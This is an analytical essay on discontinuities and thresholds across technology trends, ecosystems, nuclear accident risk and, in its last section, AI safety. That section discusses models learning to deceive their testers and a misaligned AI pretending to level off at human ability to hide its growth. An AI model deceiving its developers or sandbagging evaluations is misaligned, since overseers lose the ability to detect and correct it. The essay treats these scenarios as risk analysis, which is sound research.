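### Sudden leaps in technology trends

Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, and her essay summarises its attempt to count discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) uses "discontinuity" to mean a measured leap far beyond the earlier trend.

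AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For some suggestions, they then chose a metric, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and looked for historical data. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or only partly examined.

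AI Impacts measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

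The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 leaps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends. Of these leaps, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 trends (32% of the 38) and came from ten events, since one event can affect several trends.

| Event | What leapt | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
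| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
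| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The number of years a jump represents depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, that was a 400-year jump. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

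A leap in a trend doesn't necessarily indicate a threshold, either. Grace identifies a threshold mechanism for three of the ten events. Nuclear weapons need a critical mass of material, missiles need a minimum speed to cross an ocean, and aircraft needed enough range to cross one. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner, but planes couldn't compete with liners on ocean crossings until one could fly 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time that happened, in 1919, gradual progress had made planes so much faster that the first one across was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

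Other events on the list owe more to human decisions. Grace's best explanation for the *Great Eastern* is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good idea to build it. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells were small. Germany apparently built it to frighten Parisians, and such a gun may have been feasible for years before anyone thought it worth building.

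The data offer some support for Shah's narrower claim. Sixteen of the 38 trends were what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These accounted for 73 of the 88 leaps. Six trends measured something close to a product's actual purpose, and together they had two leaps, neither large. This fits the idea that concentrated effort smooths progress, but six trends are very few, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. Both sides of the debate can cite nuclear weapons as evidence. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to get the 7,000-year leap in energy per weight, yet the new bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

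Several famous inventions produced no large jump in the metrics the team checked. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend. Computer chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace told Filan that large discontinuities are "not never, but it's not that common". She added that their frequency is hard to estimate from this kind of search.

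The main problem is that AI Impacts went looking for leaps, so it treats 32% as a rough upper limit on the share of similar trends that contain a large, robust leap. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about leaps. He read about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called the discontinuity "big" for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) and guessed that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' standard of large and robust.

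Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgements are looser. Someone from AI Impacts replied that its team had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found a discontinuity in only three, while Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities. Sempere thinks AI Impacts' standard of robustness excludes real leaps that lack good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. Around 10% seems a fair starting point for a technology picked without regard to leaps, though it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

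### Thresholds in ecosystems

Ecologists have much more data on a closely related question. As pollution, warming or fishing increases, does an ecosystem decline steadily, or does it change little until a threshold and then collapse? The answer matters for policy because a threshold would let governments set a limit below which nature is safe.

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) draws on 4,601 measured impacts from 24 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. It groups the measurements by type of pressure and response into 36 data sets, usually described as 36 meta-analyses. Each measurement compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one. Many of the experiments imposed harsher conditions than have yet occurred in nature, which weakens the objection that thresholds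 exist but appear only under harsher conditions than those tested.

Pooling sites makes thresholds hard to see. Suppose the health of each lake in a set drops abruptly from 100 to 0 at its own level of pollution, and those levels are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The lakes' average health then falls in a straight line, just as it would if every lake declined gradually. But at a pollution level of 5, half of the lakes are at 100 and half are at 0, whereas lakes in gradual decline would all be near 50. Hillebrand and colleagues therefore tested whether the spread of responses changed as pressure increased, and whether the responses fell into separate clusters.

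Greater pressure changed the response in 23 of the 36 data sets, but the spread of responses changed significantly in only eight. In three of those it widened only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it narrowed. The other three appeared to show thresholds, in the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration. None of the 36 showed separate clusters. Responses usually worsened gradually, with a lot of variation, and even the weakest pressures sometimes changed an ecosystem more than fivefold.

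In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, Hillebrand recalls the journal's reviewers objecting that a lack of evidence for thresholds is not evidence of their absence. In response, the team expanded its simulations, creating nine types of artificial data, five with thresholds and four without. It added random noise and ran the tests on 1,000 data sets at each noise level. Without noise, the tests together identified the thresholds, though the cluster test missed them when some systems responded gradually. As noise increased, the cluster test soon failed completely, and the spread test quickly lost power unless every system had its threshold in the same place.

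Random differences among the imaginary lakes can hide the two clusters. Suppose these differences spread the groups at 0 and 100 into two equal bell curves. The curves merge into a single hump once the standard deviation of each reaches 50, half the distance between their centers. A graph of the lakes' health would then no longer show two groups, even though every lake still has a vertical wall.

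Hillebrand and colleagues are not consistent about how much noise it takes to hide a threshold. They write in their summary that "minor variances" can do so. But their methods section reports that detection stayed highly reliable while the noise was less than half the size of the signal, at least for the spread test and for a general test of whether pressure matters. The general test can't show that a threshold exists, because it also responds to gradual change. So the meaning of their result depends on how noisy the real data are. The tests would find thresholds in three of the 36 data sets if half contained them and the tests detected one in six, or if only one in twelve contained them and the tests detected them all.

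Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) defended thresholds in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*. They pointed to extensive evidence of abrupt shifts in particular ecosystems, and argued that pooled data can't overturn it because thresholds vary from place to place and may move over time. They also argued that a threshold is worth knowing about even if nobody can locate it. In experiments with Colombian fishers, knowing that a threshold existed was enough for them to avoid crossing it.

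In a published reply, Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that thresholds exist but said nobody knows what share of ecosystems the documented cases represent. Studies that look for a threshold and find none probably go unpublished. They also noted that the people in those experiments had been told about the threshold, which rarely happens in nature. They worried that limits turn into targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at the top of the recommended range, and that slow damage goes unnoticed while people watch for a collapse.

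Both sides therefore accept that many ecosystems have thresholds and that these are difficult to find in advance. Later work has mostly reinforced both points. Harper (2026) describes substantial research on tipping points in laboratories, experimental enclosures and the field. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports evidence from observations and models in several important ecosystems, and puts the number of papers on tipping points in 2025 alone at over 800. But that number won't show how common thresholds are if people who find none rarely publish. In *Towards ecosystem‐based techniques for tipping point detection*, Hemraj and Carstensen (2025) say detection remains difficult because feedback loops link the parts of an ecosystem and can also help it resist a shift. *A multi-realm perspective on applying potential tipping points to environmental decision-making* (2023)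 lists predictability first among seven challenges for managers, but still recommends that they take tipping points into account.

### Leaps in progress and leaps in harm

Neither body of evidence measures how often technologies fail abruptly. AI Impacts' trends track what people achieved, and a leap in achievement does not necessarily bring a leap in harm. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and a boiler explosion on its maiden voyage killed several people, but the ship did not sink. The George Washington Bridge, which was unusually thin for its length and followed a new theory of design, is still in use. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, another slender suspension bridge, had a shorter span and set no record for length, but it broke up in the wind four months after it opened in 1940.

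Leaps in progress still matter to failure because a large step can cross a wall without warning. Smooth progress is only partly reassuring, because the competition that Shah expects to produce it also pushes designers to trim their margins. Katz expects optimised designs to sit near walls for this reason. The industries with the smoothest progress can therefore be the ones operating closest to a wall.

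Whether a change is sudden also depends on who is affected. One commenter on Sempere's post complained that almost anything looks continuous if you search enough archives afterwards, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. This is a fair complaint when estimating harm, because the Aztecs first encountered European ships after shipbuilders had already spent centuries improving them.

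The ecological data are more useful for estimating risk, because they relate damage directly to pressure. But ecosystems contain many species with different tolerances, so an ecosystem tends to decline gradually even if each species has a sharp limit. Manufactured systems often contain many identical parts. A thousand pumps of the same model have nearly the same breaking point, so a stress that destroys one may destroy them all. The ecological data therefore probably understate how steep the walls are in standardised technology. They also don't help much in locating those walls, because the location depends on safety margins that engineers choose deliberately, and ecosystems have no designed margins.

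Selection distorts the counts in both directions. AI Impacts overcounts leaps because it sought out suspected ones, but it also misses some, because measuring a leap requires at least two earlier data points and it dropped many suggestions for lack of data. In ecology, thresholds are overrepresented in case studies but obscured when data are pooled, and most of the pooled experiments lasted no more than tens of generations of the organisms involved. None of these records can include a failure bad enough to end record-keeping.

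Anyone who still wants to use these counts as a chance per step has to decide whether a step is a new record or a year. In AI Impacts' trends, large robust leaps made up 1.4% of new data points on average. If each new record has that chance of being a leap, 50 records have about an even chance of including at least one. The same trends averaged about 0.001 such leaps a year, which gives only a 5% chance over 50 years. The yearly figure is low partly because some trends stretch back over centuries with few records.

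Leaps also tend to come in clusters. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace observed this quickly and says it needs checking. If it holds, a technology that has just made one leap is more likely than usual to keep advancing fast, and its engineers would have less time to learn from each step when they most need it.

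## Nuclear power: how steep the thresholds are and what the accident record shows

Nuclear engineers call a steep wall a cliff edge effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards for reactors, defines this in its glossary as severely abnormal plant behaviour that occurs when a small change in one parameter causes "an abrupt transition from one plant status to another".

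Under the IAEA's design requirements, designers must leave enough margin to avoid these effects. Every plant has a design basis, which includes the worst earthquake and flood it is designed to withstand. Equipment that is the last protection against a large release of radioactive material must also survive hazards worse than those in the design basis. The agency revised the requirements after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi (IAEA, 2016). SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists a related lesson from the accident, that a plant's successive layers of protection need to be independent because one flood can otherwise disable several of them together.

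These rules mostly require a reactor to operate far from its steep walls, without making the walls less steep, so somebody has to estimate where the walls are.

### Fragility curves

For earthquakes, engineers do this with fragility curves, which give the probability that a component fails at each level of load. The usual formula is

P = Φ(ln(a/A)/β),

where a is the load, A is the median capacity (the load at which failure is as likely as not) and β is the spread. The load is often the peak acceleration of the ground, in units of g.

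Suppose a pump has a median capacity of 0.9 g and an earthquake shakes it at 0.3 g. If β, the spread, is 0.2, the chance of failure is about 0.000002%, or one in 50 million. If β is 0.4, the chance is 0.3%, and if β is 0.6, it is 3.4%. Tripling β makes failure more than a million times more likely. An engineer who knows the median capacity exactly but β only roughly knows very little about the risk.

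β has two components. One is real variability, because two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a pump quite differently. The other is ignorance, because usually nobody has shaken that model of pump until it broke, and A is itself an estimate. Engineers write these as β_R and β_U and combine them by the rule β² = β_R² + β_U². Values of 0.24 for variability and 0.32 for ignorance give the 0.4 used above. They often have to choose both numbers from limited data and their own judgement.

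So a wide fragility curve doesn't necessarily mean that the pump fails gradually. With β at 0.4, its chance of failure rises from 10% at 0.54 g to 90% at 1.5 g. But if all of that spread comes from ignorance, the pump might work perfectly up to 0.7 g and not at all beyond it, and the slope would reflect only the engineer's uncertainty about where the threshold is. Even if all the spread is real variability, the curve shows the chance of failure and not the amount of damage, and in any one earthquake the pump still either works or doesn't.

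The source of the spread matters a great deal when a plant relies on backups. Two identical pumps might each have a 0.3% chance of failing in such an earthquake. If the spread comes entirely from independent differences between the pumps, both fail in about one in 110,000 such earthquakes. If it comes entirely from not knowing the breaking point they share, they always fail together, in about one in 330. A third identical pump wouldn't help in that case, but a pump of a different design might.

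Engineers can separate the two kinds of spread by drawing a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. They quote the load at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 5%. This load is A × e^(−1.65(β_R + β_U)), which for the pump is about 0.36 g, or 40% of its median capacity. When analysts carry all these uncertainties through a model of a whole plant, their estimates of how often the reactor core would suffer damage can still span a factor of a thousand.

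### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan and the tsunami that followed hit several nuclear plants. Onagawa, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, was the closest to the epicentre. IAEA (2012), the report of an expert mission to Onagawa, describes the shaking there as the strongest that any nuclear plant had experienced. The safety-related buildings were not significantly damaged, and the tsunami did more harm to the plant than the earthquake did.

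The figures for Daiichi in the table come from its owner, TEPCO, and those for Onagawa come from the mission. Each plant measures heights from its own reference level, so the two sets of heights are only roughly comparable.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Height the water reached | 11.5 to 15.5 m around Units 1 to 4, and up to 17 m in places | 13.6 m |
| Height of the ground | 10 m at Units 1 to 4, 13 m at Units 5 and 6 | 14.8 m |
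| What flooded | Almost all of the main building area, 1.5 to 5.5 m deep around most of Units 1 to 4 | Pits near the shore and part of Unit 2's basement |
| What followed | Three meltdowns | Safe shutdown of all three reactors |

The tsunami waves were of similar height at both plants, but Onagawa stood almost five metres higher than Daiichi's first four units. Control rods had already stopped the chain reactions at both plants, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat afterwards, and at Daiichi seawater disabled the electrical equipment that the operators needed to cool it. UN News (2012) reported that a 19-kilometre exclusion zone still surrounded the site a year later.

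The engineers who designed Onagawa's first unit estimated that a tsunami there would be about three metres high. They built at 14.8 metres instead, because they knew of great tsunamis in 869 and 1611 whose heights nobody had established. The actual wave came within 1.2 metres of that level, and the margin may have been even smaller. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission to visit Onagawa* puts the embankment at almost 14 metres, perhaps because the ground sank during the earthquake. Doubling the original estimate would have put the plant at six metres, less than half the height of the wave.

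Onagawa was built on high ground, but the tsunami still flooded part of Unit 2. While Unit 3 was under construction, the regulator began requiring plants to monitor the water level in their seawater intakes. Unit 2 had no room for the sensor in the usual place, so engineers fitted it in a pit with safety-related cooling pumps. When the tsunami arrived at 15:21, the pressure in the intake canal below blew open the sensor's steel housing. Seawater filled the pit, ran along a trench through gaps around the pipes, and entered the reactor building's basement, where it rose to 2.5 metres. It got through the watertight doors because they held back water from only one side.

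By 15:41 the flood had stopped one of Unit 2's two main cooling-water systems and a separate system that cooled an emergency generator, so the unit lost two of its three emergency generators. Water was also leaking towards the other main cooling system, and staff used portable pumps to keep the level down. One of the five power lines into the site was still working, and Unit 2 had only just begun to start up, so its fuel was giving off little heat. Fukushima Daiichi rated 7 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. This flood rated 2, according to the Laka Foundation's *Failure of the reactor component cooling water system and others by tsunami*.

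Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about ten kilometres south of Daiichi, came closer to disaster. The tsunami flooded its shoreline area about three metres deep. Only one outside power line survived, but it let the operators keep control. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the plant's escape to some luck and outstanding accident management.

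The outcomes at these plants suggest that only a few metres of water separated safe shutdown from meltdown, and that the threshold depended on whether a power line was still standing. The plants had different layouts, though, so their outcomes don't form a single payoff curve. Partial losses at Onagawa and Daini show that there were also intermediate states. Staff at Onagawa needed five days to get the last of the water out of Unit 2. Daiichi's Units 5 and 6 stood three metres higher than the others, had less than 1.5 metres of water around them and did not melt down, but they are weaker evidence than they look because both had shut down before the earthquake.

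### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the tsunami, the leaders of the European Union asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. It covered more than 140 reactors, according to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012). The tests assumed that an earthquake or flood had exceeded the design basis, or that a plant had lost its power, its source of cooling water, or both. Operators had to assess how much margin remained and look for cliff edges that could lead to a core melt. Eighty reviewers from 24 nations then examined the 17 national reports, as ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) describes. (ENSREG is the group of European nuclear regulators.)

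The reviewers found that countries had generally followed the guidance on earthquakes and floods. But Nuclear Engineering International reported that national regulators were inconsistent in how they treated events beyond the design basis and cliff edge effects. According to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*, the leading recommendation was for Western European regulators to write common guidance on natural hazards and on how to assess these margins. A year after Fukushima, Europe had no agreed way to measure how close its reactors were to cliff edges, so regulators in different countries might have judged the same margin differently.

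Some countries decided not to wait for better measurements before raising the threshold at which their plants would fail catastrophically. France planned a "hardened safety core" at its plants, a set of equipment meant to maintain basic safety functions in extreme situations (ASN's *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests*). This makes sense when nobody can say exactly how large a wave or earthquake to expect.

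The tests had limits as a measure of margins. Operators and national regulators carried them out voluntarily, and the European Commission said it could not guarantee the plants' safety. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that they left out ageing and design faults. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but the objection is sound. Ageing can lower a component's capacity, which moves the wall closer even if the hazard stays the same. At Onagawa, water came in through a badly placed sensor, a design fault that comparing wave height with ground height would have missed.

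### Calculated frequencies and the accident record

Long before the stress tests, the industry used probabilistic safety assessment to estimate how often a reactor would cross a threshold into serious damage. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace the combinations of failures that could follow, and give each a probability. Some of these probabilities come from fragility curves. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of serious core-damage accidents per reactor per year. The assessment for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, includes more than 200 starting events and fills over 10,000 pages. International guidelines allow one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years for older plants and one per 100,000 for new ones.

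*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) compares such figures with experience. Commercial power stations had five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, counting one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and one at each of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. That is one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000. If the true frequency had been one per 10,000 throughout, the probability of five or more accidents would have been only about 2%.

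But one wave destroyed all three Fukushima reactors. If they count as a single event, the record contains three accidents. A true frequency of one in 10,000 would produce three or more accidents 19% of the time, which is too often for the record to rule that frequency out. A frequency of one in 100,000 would produce that many only 0.05% of the time, so the older fleet as a whole cannot plausibly have been that safe.

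Some counts include far more accidents. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a campaign publication, quotes a total of 23 core melts, which is about one in 640 reactor-years and 32 times the theoretical rate. It attributes 17 of the 23 to human error. Wheatley and colleagues exclude experimental and military reactors because these were small or operated under very different conditions, and they treat melts of under 1% of a core as warnings rather than accidents. That seems right for estimating the risk of a commercial plant, but the longer list is also relevant to whether people who build reactors can foresee their failures. Shrader-Frechette's *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011) challenges the claim that core melts are rare and that Fukushima was unpredictable.

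Five accidents are also too few to show whether reactors have become safer. Wheatley and colleagues therefore use precursors, events that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong. Each precursor is given a probability that it would have led to core damage. For example, twenty precursors at 1% each add up to 0.2 expected accidents, and if they occurred over 2,000 reactor-years, the estimated frequency is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. By this method, the frequency in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to less than one per 10,000 reactor-years. The estimate is around one per 10,000 for Western Europe and Canada, and about one per 2,000 for Eastern Europe, even excluding Chernobyl.

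The fall is probably real, given its size and the retrofits and training that followed Three Mile Island. One of the paper's contributors works at Leibstadt, but the paper openly describes the method's weaknesses. The near-miss probabilities come largely from the same kind of model that the exercise is meant to check. The US regulator's models did not include 30% of the significant precursors that occurred in the decade from 2000. The method may also miss rare accidents beyond the design basis.

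That last weakness follows from the shape of the curve. On a gentle slope, bad accidents come with many moderate ones, and counting those helps to estimate the risk of bad ones. A steep wall may produce no moderate accidents. A wave that stops a metre below a plant's ground level leaves no damage, so a site can have a clean record until its first flood.

### Dragon kings

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied actual losses instead of engineering models. They collected 174 incidents and accidents from 1946 to 2014, at power plants and elsewhere in the nuclear industry, including mines and fuel factories. Each had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated each event's total cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for every death. To study the largest losses, they used only events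 above $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

The frequency of these events fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl. It settled at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one a year among the 388 reactors then operating.

The change in the size of losses was more worrying. Before 1980 the median loss was $283 million, and very large losses were rare. After 1980 the median fell to $77 million, but the losses followed a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.55, which has a far heavier tail than in the earlier examples. At that value, 12% of events above $20 million would cost more than $1 billion, and almost 1% would cost more than $100 billion. Fukushima alone, at $166 billion, accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events.

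Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. A steep wall would explain this, because better routine control keeps a plant on the level part of the curve more of the time but does not change the drop beyond it. They also offer a different explanation, that operators began reporting more small events, which alone would lower the median. The evidence for a heavier tail comes from 59 events, only a handful of them enormous.

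They also argue that the worst accidents don't belong to this tail. They call these accidents dragon kings, events so extreme that a different process must have produced them. Their best evidence is the amount of radiation released. They measure it on the scale M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the release in terabecquerels, so each extra point means ten times as much radiation. Up to about 5, larger releases become steadily rarer, as a Pareto distribution would predict. But Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union all lie between 7.3 and 8.0. The next largest release, at 5.2, was over a hundred times smaller than any of them.

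A steep wall would leave a gap like this in the record. Operators would contain accidents up to a certain severity, but beyond that one failure would set off another until most of what could escape had escaped. To test this idea, Wheatley and colleagues compared a single smooth distribution with one that had a separate cluster at the top. The second fitted significantly better (p = 0.04), but the test used only 15 releases, and they chose the test after noticing the cluster. The evidence for a separate cluster is even weaker for costs. Tests of the three costliest events gave p-values of about 0.1, and on a graph these events roughly continue the line of the others.

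A companion paper on methods, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), concludes more firmly that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, though it also reports that its tests lose power on the 20 largest losses. There are reasonable physical grounds for a runaway process, but four accidents can't establish one statistically. Such a process would also produce a wall in radiation, and harm doesn't always rise as steeply. Three Mile Island scored 7.9, almost level with Chernobyl, yet in these data it cost less than a tenth as much.

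From the frequency of accidents and the tail of the cost distribution, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, of one like Chernobyl within 27, and of one like Three Mile Island within 10. They warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), gives 60 to 150 years for an accident like Fukushima and 10 to 20 for one like Three Mile Island. Too little time has passed since Fukushima to test these estimates. If such an accident happened once every 75 years on average, there would still be about an 80% chance of going 15 years without one.

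### Objections to the data and to counting costs

Some of the most useful criticism of the study comes from Wheatley and Sornette, who co-wrote it. With new colleagues, they built a database of about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources. They describe it as much higher in quality than the earlier collection, which Sovacool had assembled with a focus on cost. That collection drew partly on newspaper articles and other reports in English, and some of its figures changed greatly between versions. A later list published by Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, puts Three Mile Island at $11 billion instead of $2.8 billion and ranks Fukushima second at an unchanged $166 billion. The event ranked first must be Chernobyl, so its estimate had risen at least fivefold from $32 billion.

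The tail exponent stayed at 0.5 to 0.6 after these revisions. It depends on the logarithms of the losses, so multiplying one or two of several dozen losses by five hardly changes it.

A deeper objection is that cost doesn't measure safety. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a minor event can become very expensive through mismanagement, concealment or tighter regulation afterwards. The third most expensive event in the 2015 data, at $15.5 billion, was the 1995 sodium leak at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan, which released no radiation outside the plant but kept it closed for years. The leak is also one of the three supposed dragon kings in the cost data. A near miss such as Daini's may cost little but be much better evidence of the danger.

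Wheatley and colleagues chose cost in 2015 because the official scale, INES, seemed worse. Only about 40% of their events had an INES score, and Fukushima's cost would have put it between 10 and 11 on a scale that stops at 7. INES also underrates near misses, since an event that had a one in ten chance of becoming another Chernobyl can score no more than 3 if the accident is averted. Their later work uses precursors to estimate how often accidents happen and costs only to estimate how bad they are, which avoids the worst faults of both measures.

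Another objection is that nuclear risk has no stable frequency to measure, because the industry changes its plants after every accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers routinely deal with learning and adaptation and still find regularities. They found a change after 1979, so the method can detect improvement, but they acknowledged that it was too early to judge the reforms after Fukushima.

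### Disagreements about shape and about data

The dispute over how many core melts have happened is almost entirely about data, not payoff curves. The count can be 3, 5 or 23, depending on the definitions of a commercial reactor, a core melt and a separate event. People also disagree about whether the largest accidents form a runaway class of their own and how large a loss is possible, and these are disagreements about the shape of the payoff curve.

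Wheatley and colleagues give enough figures in their 2015 study to compare the two. The table shows the chance that losses in a single year equal or exceed Fukushima's, for two estimates of how often events happen and two tail shapes. They use the heavier tail, with α at 0.4 for losses above $1.1 billion, to allow for dragon kings.

| Shape of the tail | 0.002 events per reactor per year | 0.003 events per reactor per year |
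|---|---|---|
| One Pareto distribution | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Heavier above $1.1 billion | 0.88% | 1.3% |

Raising the accident frequency by half changes the estimated chance of another Fukushima about as much as adding the dragon kings does. Settling the frequency would therefore reduce the uncertainty in that estimate about as much as settling whether to include the dragon kings.

The shape of the distribution at the far end matters much more for the average loss. With α below 1, the average is infinite unless losses have a ceiling. If nothing can cost more than Fukushima, the single Pareto distribution gives an average of $1.5 billion per event, and roughly the same per year. A ceiling ten times higher raises the average per event to $5.4 billion, and one a hundred times higher (about $17 trillion) raises it to $20.5 billion. The historical losses show no sign of a ceiling, so choosing one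 depends on judgement about accidents that have never happened. Wheatley and colleagues think an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

When the original study appeared, Wheatley told the University of Sussex that the risk level for nuclear power was "extremely high". Two years later, Wheatley and colleagues seemed to reverse this view, estimating the cost of accidents at about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, similar to wind and solar power and several times lower than fossil fuels. They multiplied a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 by an average cost of $100 billion, which gives $10 million per reactor per year. The earlier study's average was lower, at least with its lowest ceiling on accident costs: $1.5 billion a year shared among 388 reactors, or about $4 million each. It was more alarming because of the tail of the cost distribution,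 where a single accident can cost more than all the others combined.

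## Artificial intelligence: whether danger arrives gradually or at a threshold

Nuclear engineers have past accidents to count, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so anyone who estimates the risk has to extrapolate from weaker systems to much stronger ones. Whether that works depends on the shape of the payoff curve between them, and Kulveit thinks many other disagreements in AI safety come from disagreement about this shape.

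*Continuity Assumptions* describes the categories people tend to use when they expect danger to arrive at a threshold. One is "aligned", which describes an AI that pursues the aims its developers intended. Another is a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that removes the danger from other AIs. The usual example is burning all the world's AI chips.

| | Before the cliff | After the cliff |
|---|---|---|
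| Generality | Reasons badly about anything far from its training data | Reasons well in almost any field |
| Strength | Too weak to kill you or to help solve alignment | Could help solve alignment, but kills you by default if it isn't aligned |
| Deception | May have the wrong aims, but hides them badly | Understands you well enough that you can't detect its deception |
| Action | Weak acts | Pivotal acts |

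People who think in these two columns expect trends to break and safety methods to fail at the boundary. The rows are logically separate, since someone could expect strength to grow steadily and generality to arrive all at once. Kulveit finds that in practice the same people expect jumps in every row. He suggests that people who assume a jump in one variable tend to assume jumps in the others, until they are thinking in categories instead of quantities.

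If there is no boundary, there will be systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but does it badly. Developers could study it, test remedies on it and show it to sceptics. They might also use one generation of aligned systems to help align the next. Kulveit's example is a developer who keeps testing a large model for deception while training it. If the ability grows continuously, the model can't go from hopeless at deception to lethal in a single training step, so the developer has a chance to stop.

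A developer's chance of catching a dangerous ability as it emerges depends on how often the developer tests for it. Suppose a model's success rate at deceiving its testers rises from 10% to 90% as its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) grows tenfold. If each new model uses three times as much compute as the last, about two models will fall within that range. If the same rise takes only a 1.5-fold increase in compute, there is a 37% chance that any model will fall within the range. But a developer that pauses to test each time compute grows by 10% will get about four readings even during the steeper rise. If the success rate instead jumps straight from 10% to 90%, no amount of testing will give a reading in between.

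This assumes that the readings are accurate. An overloaded beam can't hide its cracks, but one commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to level off at about human ability until it was much stronger. A developer would then think the AI's abilities were growing slowly when they weren't.

Kulveit says that continuity does not imply safety. He can imagine a world in which developers align each system almost perfectly and people still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on. He also thinks a gradual transition would be stranger to live through than a sudden one, because politics and daily life would change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived.

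### The first critical try

In 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Kulveit counts 13 of them as depending heavily on a discontinuity. The phrase "first critical try" recurs in the argument and means the first time people have to control an AI that could kill them all if they fail.

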